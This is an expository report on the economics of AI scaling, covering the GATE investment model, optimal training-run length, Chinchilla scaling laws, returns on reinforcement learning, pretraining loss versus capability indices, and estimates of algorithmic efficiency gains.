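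In March 2025, Epoch AI released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a much larger model of investment over time that covers the world economy. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) solve it for a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker that controls the economy and wants households to be as well off as possible over time. Each year the planner divides the world's output among consumption, AI chips and data centres, hardware research, software research, and ordinary capital such as factories. It also divides compute between training models and running them.

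The planner maximises the total over time of

e^(−(r − n)t) × (c^(1−eta) − 1)/(1 − eta),

where c is consumption per person, r is the discount rate and n is population growth. The default for r is 5% a year, with a range of 3% to 7%, so delta is about 0.95. Eta, which has a default of 1.45, measures risk aversion. It also determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At 1.45, an extra dollar is worth only 37% as much to someone whose consumption has doubled.

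AI benefits the planner by automating work. Models trained with more effective compute can do a larger share of the economy's tasks, and the compute left over from training runs them as "digital workers" that do those tasks. The default assumption is that full automation requires about 10^36.5 operations of effective training compute, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41.

Software efficiency, which is A in the notation used so far, grows according to

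growth rate of A = theta × A^(−beta) × R^lambda.

R is research effort, which GATE measures by spending. Lambda is the return to doing more research at the same time, beta is the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and theta is a scaling constant. Hardware efficiency, H, is the number of operations a dollar's worth of chips can perform in a year, and it follows an equation of the same form. Growth in both slows as they approach a ceiling.

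| | Software | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending at the start | $5bn a year | $100bn a year |
| Growth in efficiency at the start | 70% a year | 27.5% a year |
| Lambda | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Beta | 0.32 | 0.077 |
| Largest possible improvement | 10,000× | 100,000× |
| Rise in spending needed to keep growth steady after efficiency doubles (ignoring the ceiling) | 4.9× | 1.5× |

The paper gives conflicting values for its software parameters. Its parameter table lists lambda as 0.0625, outside the range of 0.14 to 1 in the same row, while the text below gives 0.14. The intended value must be 0.14, since it reproduces the starting growth of 70% a year and 0.0625 would give only about 12%. The table and the text also give different values for starting research spending ($5 billion or $10 billion) and the ceiling on software (10,000× or 100,000×).

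With these numbers, doubling research spending raises the growth rate of efficiency by only 10%. At first, an extra dollar of software research still adds about 50 times as much to the growth rate of software efficiency as an extra dollar of hardware research adds to the growth rate of hardware efficiency, mainly because software spending starts out much smaller. This advantage shrinks as spending rises and as software ideas get harder to find.

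The evidence behind lambda is thin. Erdil and colleagues started from an estimate of 0.4 for the effect of human effort on the chess program Stockfish, which had by far the best data. They multiplied it by 0.35 because more money doesn't buy proportionally more effort. The upper end of their range is 1, at which doubling research spending would double the growth rate. Comparisons of research with compute that use GATE therefore depend heavily on a number that nobody has measured for frontier AI.

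### Existing chips and new ones

GATE treats software and hardware gains differently. A better algorithm can run on every chip the developer already owns, while a better chip design helps only when someone buys the new chips. With C for total effective compute, the equation is

yearly change in C = C × (growth rate of A) − 0.3 × C + (new chip investment × H × A).

Software gains multiply the whole stock in the first term. Hardware gains enter only through H in the last term, alongside new purchases. The middle term is depreciation at 30% a year, a figure Erdil and colleagues took from the failure rate of chips in a supercomputer.

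Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and is about to buy another 20. Doubling software efficiency would give it 240 units of effective compute, and doubling hardware efficiency would give it 140. The difference narrows as newer chips replace the old stock, half of which wears out in a little over two years at a depreciation rate of 30% a year. Software's advantage is mostly that its gains arrive sooner, which matters more to a planner with a high discount rate.

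Buying compute quickly is also expensive. GATE assumes that rapid expansion runs into shortages of chip factories and equipment, so costs rise steeply with the rate of building. With the default settings, adding 10% to the world's compute in a year costs about a third more per chip than expanding very slowly, and doubling it in a year costs ten times as much. These costs encourage the planner to start early and spread its purchases over several years.

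### What the planner chooses

Erdil and colleagues solve the model numerically. They start with a guess about how to divide output and compute in each of 160 years, 800 choices in all, then improve the whole plan by gradient ascent. They report results for the first 80 years. The method can stop at a local optimum, and the paper's appendix still contains an editorial note to explain how the solver avoids one.

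The best-known result concerns total investment, not how to divide it between research and compute. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. By comparison, Stargate, OpenAI's plan for new data centres, was a $500 billion commitment. The planner spends so much because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, which makes automating their work sooner extremely valuable. Most of the spending comes well before the benefits.

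Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the article that launched the model, puts the planner's initial investment at about 20% of world output. It describes this as unrealistic and advises against treating the results as precise predictions. Potlogea and Ho see the results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they are not sure why actual investment is so much lower. The possible explanations they mention are regulation, taxes, the cost of robots for physical work, and investors seeing something important that the model leaves out. The last explanation deserves a lot of weight, because the same default settings produce 23% growth in the world economy in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

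GATE has an optional setting, called the R&D wedge, that makes its planner undervalue research. In a real market, a company captures only part of the benefit of the research it pays for, so it does less than would be best for society. The setting imitates this by making the planner act as if only a fraction of its research spending, one eighth by default, had any effect. The planner bases its whole plan on this mistaken belief and never revises it, and the simulation then applies the true returns.

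Potlogea and Ho used a wedge of 10, which means the planner believes that only a tenth of its research spending counts. They found that this barely changed investment in 2025, perhaps partly because lambda is low, so the planner expects efficiency to grow only 28% more slowly. The wedge also doesn't apply to spending on chips, so it doesn't reduce the main reason to invest in AI, which is the value of automating work.

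### Growth changes the discount rate

The 5% in GATE is the rate at which the planner discounts well-being. The rate at which it discounts goods is higher when consumption is growing, because an extra dollar matters less to richer people. Economists write the effective rate as

effective discount rate = r + eta × growth in consumption per person.

At 3% growth, the discount rate is 5% + 1.45 × 3%, or about 9%, and at 20% growth it is 34%. A planner that expects AI to make everyone much richer therefore has less reason to give up consumption now for a fixed gain later.

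This can change the choice between research and scaling. If the units in the worked example are goods, research is worth 41 units and scaling 28 at 3% growth, but at 20% growth research is worth 10 and scaling 20. The two are worth the same when growth is just under 7%. But a better algorithm may be worth more in a larger economy. If both gains grow in proportion to consumption, the net rate at 20% growth is only 14%, and research is worth slightly more than scaling.

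A constant delta therefore poorly describes a period in which growth speeds up. GATE keeps r constant, but its effective discount rate changes from year to year along with consumption. The 5% may be too high for the way GATE uses it. Erdil and colleagues justify it with the rates governments use to discount future costs and benefits, which usually already allow for growth. GATE applies the 5% to well-being and then adds the effect of growth on top.

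### Perfect foresight and the missing companies

In its basic form, GATE gives the planner perfect foresight. The planner knows how much compute will automate each task, how quickly research will yield returns and where the ceilings are, so it has no reason to explore.

An optional setting makes the planner uncertain about how far automation can go. The planner considers several possible futures that look identical at first, and in some of them automation stops partway no matter how much compute the planner adds. Potlogea and Ho set a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together with the R&D wedge, this cut initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%.

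The planner finds out which future it is in only by training larger models, so scaling also provides useful information, as trying a new architecture does in the bandit example. GATE does not include such bets on research, because its algorithms improve smoothly with spending. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that a single measure of effective compute cannot distinguish improvements that make existing abilities cheaper from those that make new abilities possible. The model may therefore undervalue research that usually fails but occasionally makes something new possible.

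GATE's use of a planner instead of companies also affects its results. The planner counts the benefits to everyone, whoever makes a discovery. A company counts its own revenue, which depends on being ahead of its rivals, and it may need results before its next round of funding. Competition can matter far more than the discount rate. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which discounts at only 0.25% a month, most of the incentive to hurry comes from the contest for commercial leadership. GATE's results are therefore a better guide to what might be worth doing for the world than to how a company should spend its budget.

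### When to start a training run

Even a developer that doesn't discount the future has a reason to wait, because progress elsewhere means that a run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, used this reasoning to estimate how long a training run should last.

Suppose a developer wants as much training compute per dollar as possible by a fixed deadline. The total is the efficiency of its chips, H, multiplied by the length of the run, L. If it waits a little longer before buying the chips, H rises at a rate g but the run gets shorter. A delay of one day raises H by g days' worth of growth and cuts the run by one day out of L. The gain and the loss are equal when

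L = 1/g.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated that hardware was improving at a continuous rate of 0.281 a year, which gives a run of 3.6 years. Anything else that improves while the developer waits makes the best run shorter:

| What improves over time | Best length of run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months |
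| All three, adding new chips during the run | 10.2 months |

Rising budgets matter less if the developer can add chips partway through training, because it can then use the extra money without delaying the whole run. Algorithmic improvements still matter, because the calculation assumes that the developer cannot change its training method once the run starts.

Developers rarely work to a fixed deadline, but Sevilla and colleagues argue that competition has much the same effect. Many laboratories start runs at different times, and the new model trained with the most compute in any quarter will tend to come from a run close to the best length. The calculation applies to developers that buy their chips. Those that rent a small share of a large cloud have a reason to wait even longer, then use many more chips for a short time. Uncertainty also favours shorter runs, because a long one ties up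 money the developer may later want for something else.

Epoch AI has since updated the estimate for hardware and algorithms to 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The main change is faster algorithmic progress, now estimated at 3× a year. Hardware improves 1.35× a year, for a combined continuous growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Frontier runs have been getting 1.4× longer each year since 2020. At that pace, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

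Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so compute may grow more slowly once runs stop getting longer. Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI said on its podcast in September 2025 that without this contribution, training compute would grow 2.5× to 3× a year. Developers could make up some of the difference by using more of their chips for each run. She thought three to six months was a reasonable length for a run, partly because a company still has a lot of work to do after the main run before it can sell the model.

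The best length for a training run also depends on how productive research is. The same formula would give 17 months if algorithms improved 1.5× a year instead of 3×, and less than five months if they improved 10× a year. Faster research lets each unit of training compute achieve more, but it also shortens how long any one run is worth continuing.

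## Scaling experiments on parameters, data and compute

The worked examples so far used invented exponents. Developers estimate real ones with scaling experiments. They train a series of models that differ only in size, data or compute, and measure how performance changes. These experiments come closest to measuring marginal returns directly, because developers can change one input at a time.

### How a scaling experiment works

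Researchers choose one design, such as a dense Transformer, and train it at many sizes, from tiny to the largest their compute budget allows. They also vary how much text each version trains on. Then they test every model on text left out of its training.

The usual score is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and researchers average this over the test text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39. No model can reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit an equation to the losses and check it by using it to predict the result of a larger run.

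They also need to know how much compute each run takes. A dense model needs about six operations per parameter for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens, training compute is

T ≈ 6 × N × D.

### From larger models to more data

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that loss followed a power law in parameters, data or compute when the other two were plentiful. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by 5%, and using ten times as much compute, allocated optimally, cut it by about 11%. The network's shape had little effect, even when the ratio of width to depth varied 40-fold.

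"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models. The best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the best amount of data as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model more than five times larger on less than twice as much text. Larger models learned more from each token, so it was efficient to train a very large one and end training long before it stopped improving.

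Many developers made their models larger without adding much training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer after training more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best balance in three ways:

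- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the model within each. Loss fell and then rose again as the model grew, so each budget had a visible best size.
- They fitted one equation to all the final losses.

All three methods implied that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. To test this, the team used Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times the data. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and its score of 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was more than seven points higher than Gopher's.

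Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run, which reduces the final loss. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model, about 130 billion tokens long, and measured some losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses were worse than they would have been in runs planned to end at that point. This made short runs look worse than they were and distorted the estimate of how the best model size grows with compute. Kaplan's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

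### The marginal returns

Hoffmann and colleagues' equation splits the loss into three parts:

L = L₀ + j/N^u + k/D^v.

L₀ is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second part is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data. The marginal returns are the reductions in loss from one more parameter and one more token:

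return on a parameter = u × j/N^(u+1), return on a token = v × k/D^(v+1).

The coefficients first published for this equation were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original charts and fitted the equation again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as the Hoffmann team later confirmed, and the paper had also rounded its results too heavily. The corrected version is

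L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

For Chinchilla this gives a loss of 1.974, of which 0.081 comes from limited parameters and 0.075 from limited data. Another billion parameters would lower the loss by 0.00040, and another 20 billion tokens would lower it by 0.00039. Each would raise training compute by 1.4%, so Chinchilla came very close to meeting the equal-return rule. Gopher did not, because at its size 1% more data would have reduced the loss nearly three times as much as 1% more parameters.

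The next table starts from Chinchilla and gives the loss after larger increases in training compute.

| Training compute | Extra parameters only | Extra data only | Both in equal proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.956 | 1.957 | 1.956 |
| 4× | 1.943 | 1.944 | 1.940 |
| 16× | 1.923 | 1.926 | 1.913 |
| 1,024× | 1.900 | 1.905 | 1.863 |
| Unlimited | 1.892 | 1.899 | 1.817 |

Doubling Chinchilla's parameters lowers the loss by 0.0175, doubling its data lowers it by 0.0168, and doubling both lowers it by 0.0343 for four times the compute. The choice of input therefore hardly matters for a single doubling. But the next three doublings of the parameters alone lower the loss by 0.0137, 0.0108 and 0.0085, and each takes twice as much compute as the one before. The limited data adds 0.075 to the loss however large the model becomes. With about 60 times Chinchilla's compute, expanding both inputs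 equally would reach a loss that no number of extra parameters could reach on the same data.

These figures extrapolate the equation well beyond the models it was fitted to, none of which had more than about 16 billion parameters. The standard error on L₀ is 0.03, nearly as large as the gain from doubling both inputs, although errors in the coefficients partly offset each other.

The equation's coefficients have since been corrected, which is another reason for caution. With the original coefficients, the predicted drop in loss from doubling Chinchilla's data was 0.025, 1.5 times the corrected figure. The original equation also gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two methods in the same paper supported roughly the 20 that Chinchilla used. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in training set-up and curve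 fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to check those conclusions.

Chinchilla's central recommendation has held up better than its coefficients. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes as compute grows because the exponents u and v are nearly equal. The best ratio does depend on the data, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite work that found a lower ratio was best with higher-quality text.

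The form of the equation may also need to change. In Hoffmann's version, the return on an extra parameter is the same however much data the model has, while in Kaplan's it depends on the amount of data. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two, which cut the error in predictions for larger models by about two thirds on one set of training runs. For the furthest extrapolations in that set, the combined equation was hardly more accurate than Hoffmann's.

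### Smaller models and sparse models

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only for that purpose. A developer with many customers also has to run the model, and smaller models are cheaper to run.

According to the corrected equation, a model half the size of Chinchilla needs 2.6 times as much data and 30% more training compute to reach the same loss, but it then uses half as much compute for each token it processes. A quarter-size model would need 21 times the data and more than five times the training compute. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of data would be enough. Moderate overtraining is therefore worthwhile for a widely used model, but the extra training compute rises steeply as the model shrinks. So a developer's choice of a smaller model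 is weak evidence about the return on parameters in training, since the developer may expect to use a lot of compute on inference.

Sparse models complicate the comparison further because they have two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number used on any one token. The second determines most of the compute. The usual design, called a mixture of experts, divides parts of the network into many "experts" and sends each token to a few of them, so adding experts increases the total count while leaving compute per token almost unchanged.

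Extra parameters in a sparse model may lower the loss for very little additional compute, although the developer still needs enough memory to hold them. An equation with a single parameter count, N, can't describe this. Hoffmann and colleagues point to early evidence that the benefit shrinks in very large models, but they add that the study behind it used a fixed amount of training data, which may have made the benefit look too small.

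### Reinforcement learning

The equations above cover pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards and rewards the model for good answers, began as a small part of total training compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used about 4% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, its first two generations of reasoning models.

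Toby Ord estimates that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute helps only as much as 100 times more inference compute. He bases this mainly on OpenAI's chart for o1, in which 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times more inference raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord combined his estimate with others of how inference compares with pretraining, and concluded in October 2025 that a gain the size of a full GPT generation would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

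Ord argues that the early gains from scaling reinforcement learning needed little extra compute only because the starting amount was so small. If reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises by only 9%. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times larger. This part of the argument is arithmetic, so it holds even if Ord's estimates of the returns are wrong.

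Controlled experiments from about the same time give a more detailed picture. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, meaning hours of work by one AI chip. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers and tested it on 1,000 similar problems, with 16 attempts at each. The share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

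pass rate = start + (ceiling − start)/(1 + (M/T)^w).

T is the compute used for reinforcement learning, M is the amount of compute that yields half the possible gain, and w sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the team's largest run closely predicted the next 50,000.

In one set of experiments, their recommended method, ScaleRL, had a w of about 2, so four times as much compute takes a model from 20% to 80% of its possible gain. Ord estimated that raising a score from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much compute. But ScaleRL's curve then flattens quickly. A model that has used ten times M has 99% of the possible gain, so more compute adds almost nothing. ScaleRL's ceiling on the test problems was a pass rate of 61%.

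The two results may be compatible. Khatri and colleagues studied one model trained on one set of problems. A company that scales reinforcement learning 10,000-fold also has to find new problems and let its models write longer answers. Its progress may therefore consist of many steep curves in succession, which would look like one shallow curve over the whole range.

Research can raise a model's performance ceiling, which extra compute can't do. When Khatri and colleagues changed an early version of their method to use more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Many other changes affected only how fast the model approached its ceiling, and some methods that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones.

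Larger models helped too. A sparse model with 17 billion active parameters overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using only one sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, and it had a much higher performance ceiling. The return on reinforcement learning therefore depends on how much the developer has already invested in pretraining.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied this more systematically. They used reinforcement learning on 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, and more than 50,000 mathematics problems. The share of wrong answers fell as a power law in compute. Larger models had a steeper slope, but with diminishing gains:

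slope = maximum slope/(1 + N₀/N).

A model of size N₀ has half the maximum slope, and a model three times that size has three quarters. The gains from larger models shrank noticeably beyond 32 billion parameters. With the same compute, the 32-billion-parameter model initially outperformed the 72-billion-parameter model because it could take more training steps. An equation fitted to the smaller models predicted the largest model's results well.

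Tan and colleagues also found that repeating the same problems up to 25 times, instead of adding new ones, did no significant harm, although 100 repetitions did. While the models improved at mathematics, their scores on code and science barely rose, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A developer that wants broad gains may therefore have to pay for training in many areas, and a steep slope on one mathematics test doesn't reflect that cost.

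Nobody yet knows which equation remains accurate when extrapolated to much more compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with one in which scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the existing results almost perfectly, because most runs end long before the plateau. Forecasts in mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting, while forecasts in coding and planning were less reliable. Ord's argument depends on thousandfold increases in compute, far beyond that range.

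### Does a lead in compute fade?

The pretraining equation implies that a company's advantage from having more compute than another shrinks as both their budgets grow by the same factor. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, bases its argument on this. Suppose one company has Chinchilla's training budget, its rival has 100 times more, and both divide their compute well between parameters and data. The corrected equation puts the rival's loss 0.088 lower. If both budgets grow 10,000-fold, the gap shrinks to 0.017.

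Whether this matters depends on what a small difference in loss is worth. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that it can be worth a lot in long tasks. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it has an even chance of finishing a task of

H = ln 0.5/ln p

steps. At an accuracy of 99% per step, H is 69. At 99.5% it is 138, and at 99.9% it is 693. A test with one-step questions would barely register the improvement from 99% to 99.5%, but the model can now finish tasks twice as long.

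We can compare the two arguments by assuming that the error rate per step is proportional to the part of the loss that training can remove. In the example above, the richer company's removable loss is 44% of its rival's both before and after the budgets grow. Its models can therefore finish tasks about 2.3 times as long as its rival's can, even as the gap in loss almost disappears. Under the same assumption, the lead stays valuable, but doubling the length of task would take nearly 50 times as much training compute.

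The main uncertainty is whether errors keep falling in this way. If some errors remain however good the model becomes, perhaps because instructions are ambiguous, both companies will approach the same limit and the smaller one will catch up. The assumption that every step is equally reliable is also false for real models. Sinha, Arun and colleagues found that accuracy fell as tasks got longer, partly because a model was more likely to make mistakes when it could still see its earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but letting a model reason before each answer reduced it. But a model that notices and corrects its errors can finish much longer tasks than the formula suggests.

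### Loss and capability

Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens are unrelated to whether a model can prove a theorem or fix a program. Developers therefore also use capability scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has recently risen roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

Since late 2024, scores have risen 14 points a year while training compute has grown fivefold a year, a gain of about 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If algorithms also became three times more efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, effective compute grew 15-fold a year and the gain was about 12 points per tenfold increase. Even if this gain stays constant, returns diminish steeply, because each tenfold increase requires ten times as much additional compute as the last and adds the same number of points.

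The slope also changes when developers find a new way to use compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models and reinforcement learning were coming into wide use. Training compute had been growing at about the same rate since 2020, so the ECI gain per tenfold increase in compute nearly doubled. A slope measured before 2024 would have badly underestimated later gains.

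In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nevertheless published the company's pretraining losses and proposed using them as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

On OpenAI's internal code, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki mainly argues that benchmarks become obsolete as models master them, while loss has remained informative from one generation to the next. But loss can't be used to predict which abilities will appear, and he acknowledges that nobody could have predicted these mathematical abilities from it.

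Pachocki also points out that equal reductions in loss aren't equally valuable, because the lowest possible loss is unknown. If it were 0.60 on this text, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable loss, while a fall from 0.80 to 0.72 would remove two fifths. Progress could therefore look slower on the chart even while models were improving more.

Comparisons between companies are harder still, because each uses its own test text and its own way of dividing text into tokens. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised this objection and that researchers at Google DeepMind said a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

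The most serious problem is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 experiments and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, regards loss as an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), his reply to Pachocki, he emphasises that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

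IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 and o3 provide one of the clearest public comparisons between two ways of using compute. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o after a much larger pretraining effort, while o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o after reasoning training, with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning, but o3 also uses more inference compute on each answer. The figures also don't establish that pretraining had stopped yielding gains. GPT-4.5 had no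 comparable reasoning training, and Khatri and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger starting model would have gained more from it.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet similarly had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is partly a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out. If the recent fall is real, pretraining is producing gains again after a period in which most of them came from reinforcement learning and inference. Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, so it can't be credited to scale alone.

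Frontier models don't always need record amounts of training compute. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). That is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out in 2025.

Kaplan is concerned that developers would respond to a limit on loss. GPT-4.5 would reach the limit before the more capable o3, and a company that had to stop there could put more compute into reinforcement learning or spend the time looking for better training methods.

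## The historical record of algorithms and architectures

Scaling experiments measure the return on compute by holding algorithms fixed. The return on research is harder to isolate, because nobody keeps a direct record of how much better algorithms become each year. Most estimates are based on the progress that remains after accounting for compute.

### Progress as a residual

Economists work out how much of an economy's growth came from extra workers and machines, and call the rest productivity growth, or the Solow residual. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers usually estimate algorithmic efficiency as a residual too. If capability is Y = A × T, with Y measured in units of effective compute, then algorithmic efficiency A is Y/T.

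Suppose one model reaches a certain score with 100 units of training compute, and two years later another reaches it with 10. Algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold, or 3.2× a year. This figure includes everything other than compute that helped the second model, such as cleaner training data. It also includes any error in the compute estimates, which are often guesses for commercial models.

Researchers commonly calculate the residual in two ways. The first is to pick a level of capability and track the least compute used to reach it. This requires few assumptions but often leaves only a handful of models to compare. The second is to fit an equation relating capability to compute and release date across many models. This uses more of the data but can give badly wrong estimates if the equation is wrong.

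### Early estimates

Hernandez and Brown used the first method and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7× a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed how much such results depend on the chosen level of performance. In their data, the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months (a gain of 2.9× a year), while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months (about 250,000× a year). Only the newest models reach a very high threshold, so the record is short and one efficient model can dominate it.

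In 2024, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues applied the second method to hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. They adapted the Hoffmann equation so that a parameter or token counted for more each year. The compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×. Many forecasts take their 3× figure from this result.

The equation assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption can bias the result, because developers know how good their algorithms are when they decide how much data and compute to use. If those with the best algorithms also use the most data, the equation attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If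 good algorithms instead let developers stay ahead with less data, the equation overestimates it.

The second error may be large. Experiments with fixed algorithms put the exponent on data at about 0.37, but the 2024 study's estimate was about 0.04. The logarithmic rate of progress is the yearly trend divided by this exponent, so Whitfill calculates that the estimated rate could be nine times too high. Correcting it would reduce 3× a year to about 1.13×. He calls this a first-pass estimate because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

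### Why later estimates disagree

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* arrives at 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of about 2× to 37×. It measures capability by the time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation organisation METR. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. The calculation is

growth of A = (growth of time horizon ÷ elasticity) − growth of T,

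where the growth rates are continuous and the elasticity is that of the time horizon with respect to training compute.

As an illustration, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3× a year. With an elasticity of 0.45, that requires effective compute to grow 14× a year. If training compute grew 4×, algorithms must have supplied the remaining factor of 3.5. An elasticity of 0.35 would raise the algorithmic factor to 7.4, and one of 0.6 would lower it to 1.8. The paper's elasticity estimate comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, so its wide interval is unsurprising.

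Benchmark scores suggest faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimated 6× a year with its main method, and 10× or 20× with two others. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Ho reviews these and other estimates and settles on 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. His figure is meant to include gains from the later stages of training, which the 2024 study left out. Early reasoning models, for example, improved scores on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as ten times more training compute would have. But developers publish little about how much compute those stages use, and Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

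The highest estimates measure how quickly developers catch up with an existing capability. One in Ho's review has a median of 16× a year, and its author's overall guess is 20×. Catching up is easier than going first, partly because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the original, and distillation would not have helped build the original.

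Catch-up rates also depend on how efficient the first model was. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold gain over twelve months gives an annual efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold.

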